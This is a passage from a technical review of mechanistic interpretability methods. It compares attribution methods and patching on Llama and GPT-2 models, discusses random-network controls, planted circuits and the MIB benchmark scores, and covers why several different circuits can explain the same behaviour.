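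On 200 prompts from the Mary and John task, Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both LTP and exact patching. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had a negligible effect, so their order hardly matters. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905.

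A second test removed or restored components in order of their attribution scores and measured the probability of the right answer. On factual prompts, LTP scored 123.5, compared with 92.8 for the next best method. On the Mary and John task, it scored 86.9, below the 92.9 of a baseline that ranks attention heads by the size of their activations. That baseline doesn't take into account which answer is being explained, so its higher score suggests that the test isn't very good at distinguishing a faithful attribution from a list of heads with large activations.

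LTP also gives up most of the conservation that LRP started with. Each layer loses about 2.3% of the relevance, and on 200 factual prompts the sum of the input scores differed from the logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses language models' errors, likewise uses a version of LRP that relaxes conservation because it was more faithful than the alternatives. Scores that add up to the output are convenient, but their accuracy doesn't seem to come from this property.

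### What researchers find in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis indicated brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers, and have matched algorithms to the activity of random networks.

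The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on random versions of the network. If $B$ random networks are analysed, and $n$ of them fit their explanations at least as well as the trained network fits its own, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks can be enough to bring $p$ below 0.05. If none of them does as well as the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

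*The Dead Salmons* applies this to probes, small classifiers that read a property from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than their random versions. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers on top reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were clearly significantly better than the random layers.

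BERT's layers can still carry information about sentiment despite these results, because words such as "awful" are in the input and much of that information survives a pass through random layers. The comparison separates what was already there from what the trained layers add, which is usually the subject of a claim about a layer. The zero layer weights in *NFT-K*, whose shares were all close to half, would be good candidates for the same test.

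Ablation and patching results can be accurate even in a random network, because the network still computes something. Removing one of its heads has a real effect, which an accurate attribution should reflect. Random networks are useful as a control for the further claim that a trained network learned a particular mechanism. If circuits of the same size reproduce a random network's behaviour as well as the proposed circuit reproduces the trained network's, then reproducing the behaviour is poor evidence for that claim.

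### Planting a mechanism

Rätsch and colleagues hid motifs in artificial DNA to test whether kernel weights would reveal them. The closest equivalent for transformers is Tracr, a tool from 2023 that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know what every part does. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench (2024) trains networks to follow a chosen program. The training requires that swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as the program predicts, and that components outside the planned circuit don't affect the output.

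Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included a network of this kind in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They planted a circuit for the Mary and John task and used the AUC to score how well each method ranks the circuit's connections above the rest.

These conditions favour the methods, because the network has only one route to the answer. Training removed the others, and the network learned the remaining one through the same kind of activation swap that patching uses. A method that fails here has a serious problem, while success shows that it can find a circuit when there is only one.

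### The benchmark and its scores

The benchmark's other four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, are ordinary language models whose circuits nobody knows. The tasks are the names task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from each method's ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure how much of the model's logit difference each one recovers. They use two summary scores:

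- **CPR** is the area under the curve of recovery against size, and higher is better. It rewards finding components that help the right answer.
- **CMD** is the area between that curve and 1, the full model's level, and 0 is best. It rewards matching the model, including whatever the model does wrong.

Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution and learned masks did best at finding circuits. In a separate test of locating concepts inside a layer, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. In a competition on the benchmark later that year, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Unstable scores therefore seem to be a useful warning in practice.

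*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned mask that was the leading entry in September 2026. The method gives every component a score. At each training step, it picks a budget $k$ at random and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with a mask value of 0.3 outputs 30% of its value on the original prompt plus 70% of its value on a matched prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the scores give a single ranking that works for circuits of every size.

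Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score only about 1. The higher score means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose it. Since CPR is the area under the curve and CMD is the area between the curve and 1, a CPR of 5.6 also implies a CMD of at least 4.6. So a ranking with this score is good at finding the components that promote an answer, but its circuits poorly describe how the whole model combines evidence for and against that answer.

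Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. Very high recovery at one circuit size can hide poor recovery at another, and large circuits dominate the area, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25. They add a measure of how often the circuit scores the right answer above the alternative, with more weight on small circuits. On this measure, their method was the best or close behind integrated gradients, depending on the type of component.

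They also compared the rankings from different methods. The weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution mostly about MLP blocks and much less about attention heads. This fits the RelP results, where the ordinary gradient failed worst on MLP outputs. The stronger methods, including patching one component at a time, largely agreed with each other.

### Several right answers in one small network

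Agreement between methods is reassuring only if there is one right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is one, using networks small enough that they could check every possible explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions and found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour, as well as several interpretations of the same circuit. When they started instead with a proposed algorithm and looked for a match in the network's activity, they found that different algorithms could fit the same network. According to *The Dead Salmons*, many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers keep only those that are faithful and as small as possible.

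*The Dead Salmons* explains the reason with a version of our toy network in which A and B both copy the input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all sufficient. A and B are interchangeable, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between {A} and {B}. Matryoshka attribution has the same problem. With a budget of 1, the smooth version of the network, $a + b - ab$, outputs 0.75 if both masks are 0.5 and reaches 1 only if one mask is 1 and the other is 0. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart, and small chance differences determine which part ranks first.

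Requiring the explanation to predict more solves the problem here. If the input is set to 0 but A is forced on, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B on rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. In general, adding interventions that an explanation has to predict can only reduce the number of explanations that predict everything correctly. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to try them all.

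Shi and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests for circuits that are too large for such a search. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part of the circuit is necessary. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. The circuits built into a network by hand matched the ideal well, so the tests can recognise a good circuit. Those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Passing the tests wouldn't show that a circuit is the only one that could explain the behaviour.

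Failures on small or artificial networks probably carry over to large ones better than successes do. The $z^+$ rule, for example, loses more information as the number of layers grows. A high score on a planted circuit may not carry over, because the network it comes from lacks the backups and counterweights that are common in language models. Multiple explanations also occur outside toy networks, as with the two GPT-2 circuits that overlapped by 4%.

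One advantage of large language models is that an explanation could be tested on millions of different prompts, each of which might rule out some alternative explanations. A logical function of a few inputs allows far fewer tests. Studies that find and test a circuit on a single sentence template lose most of this advantage.
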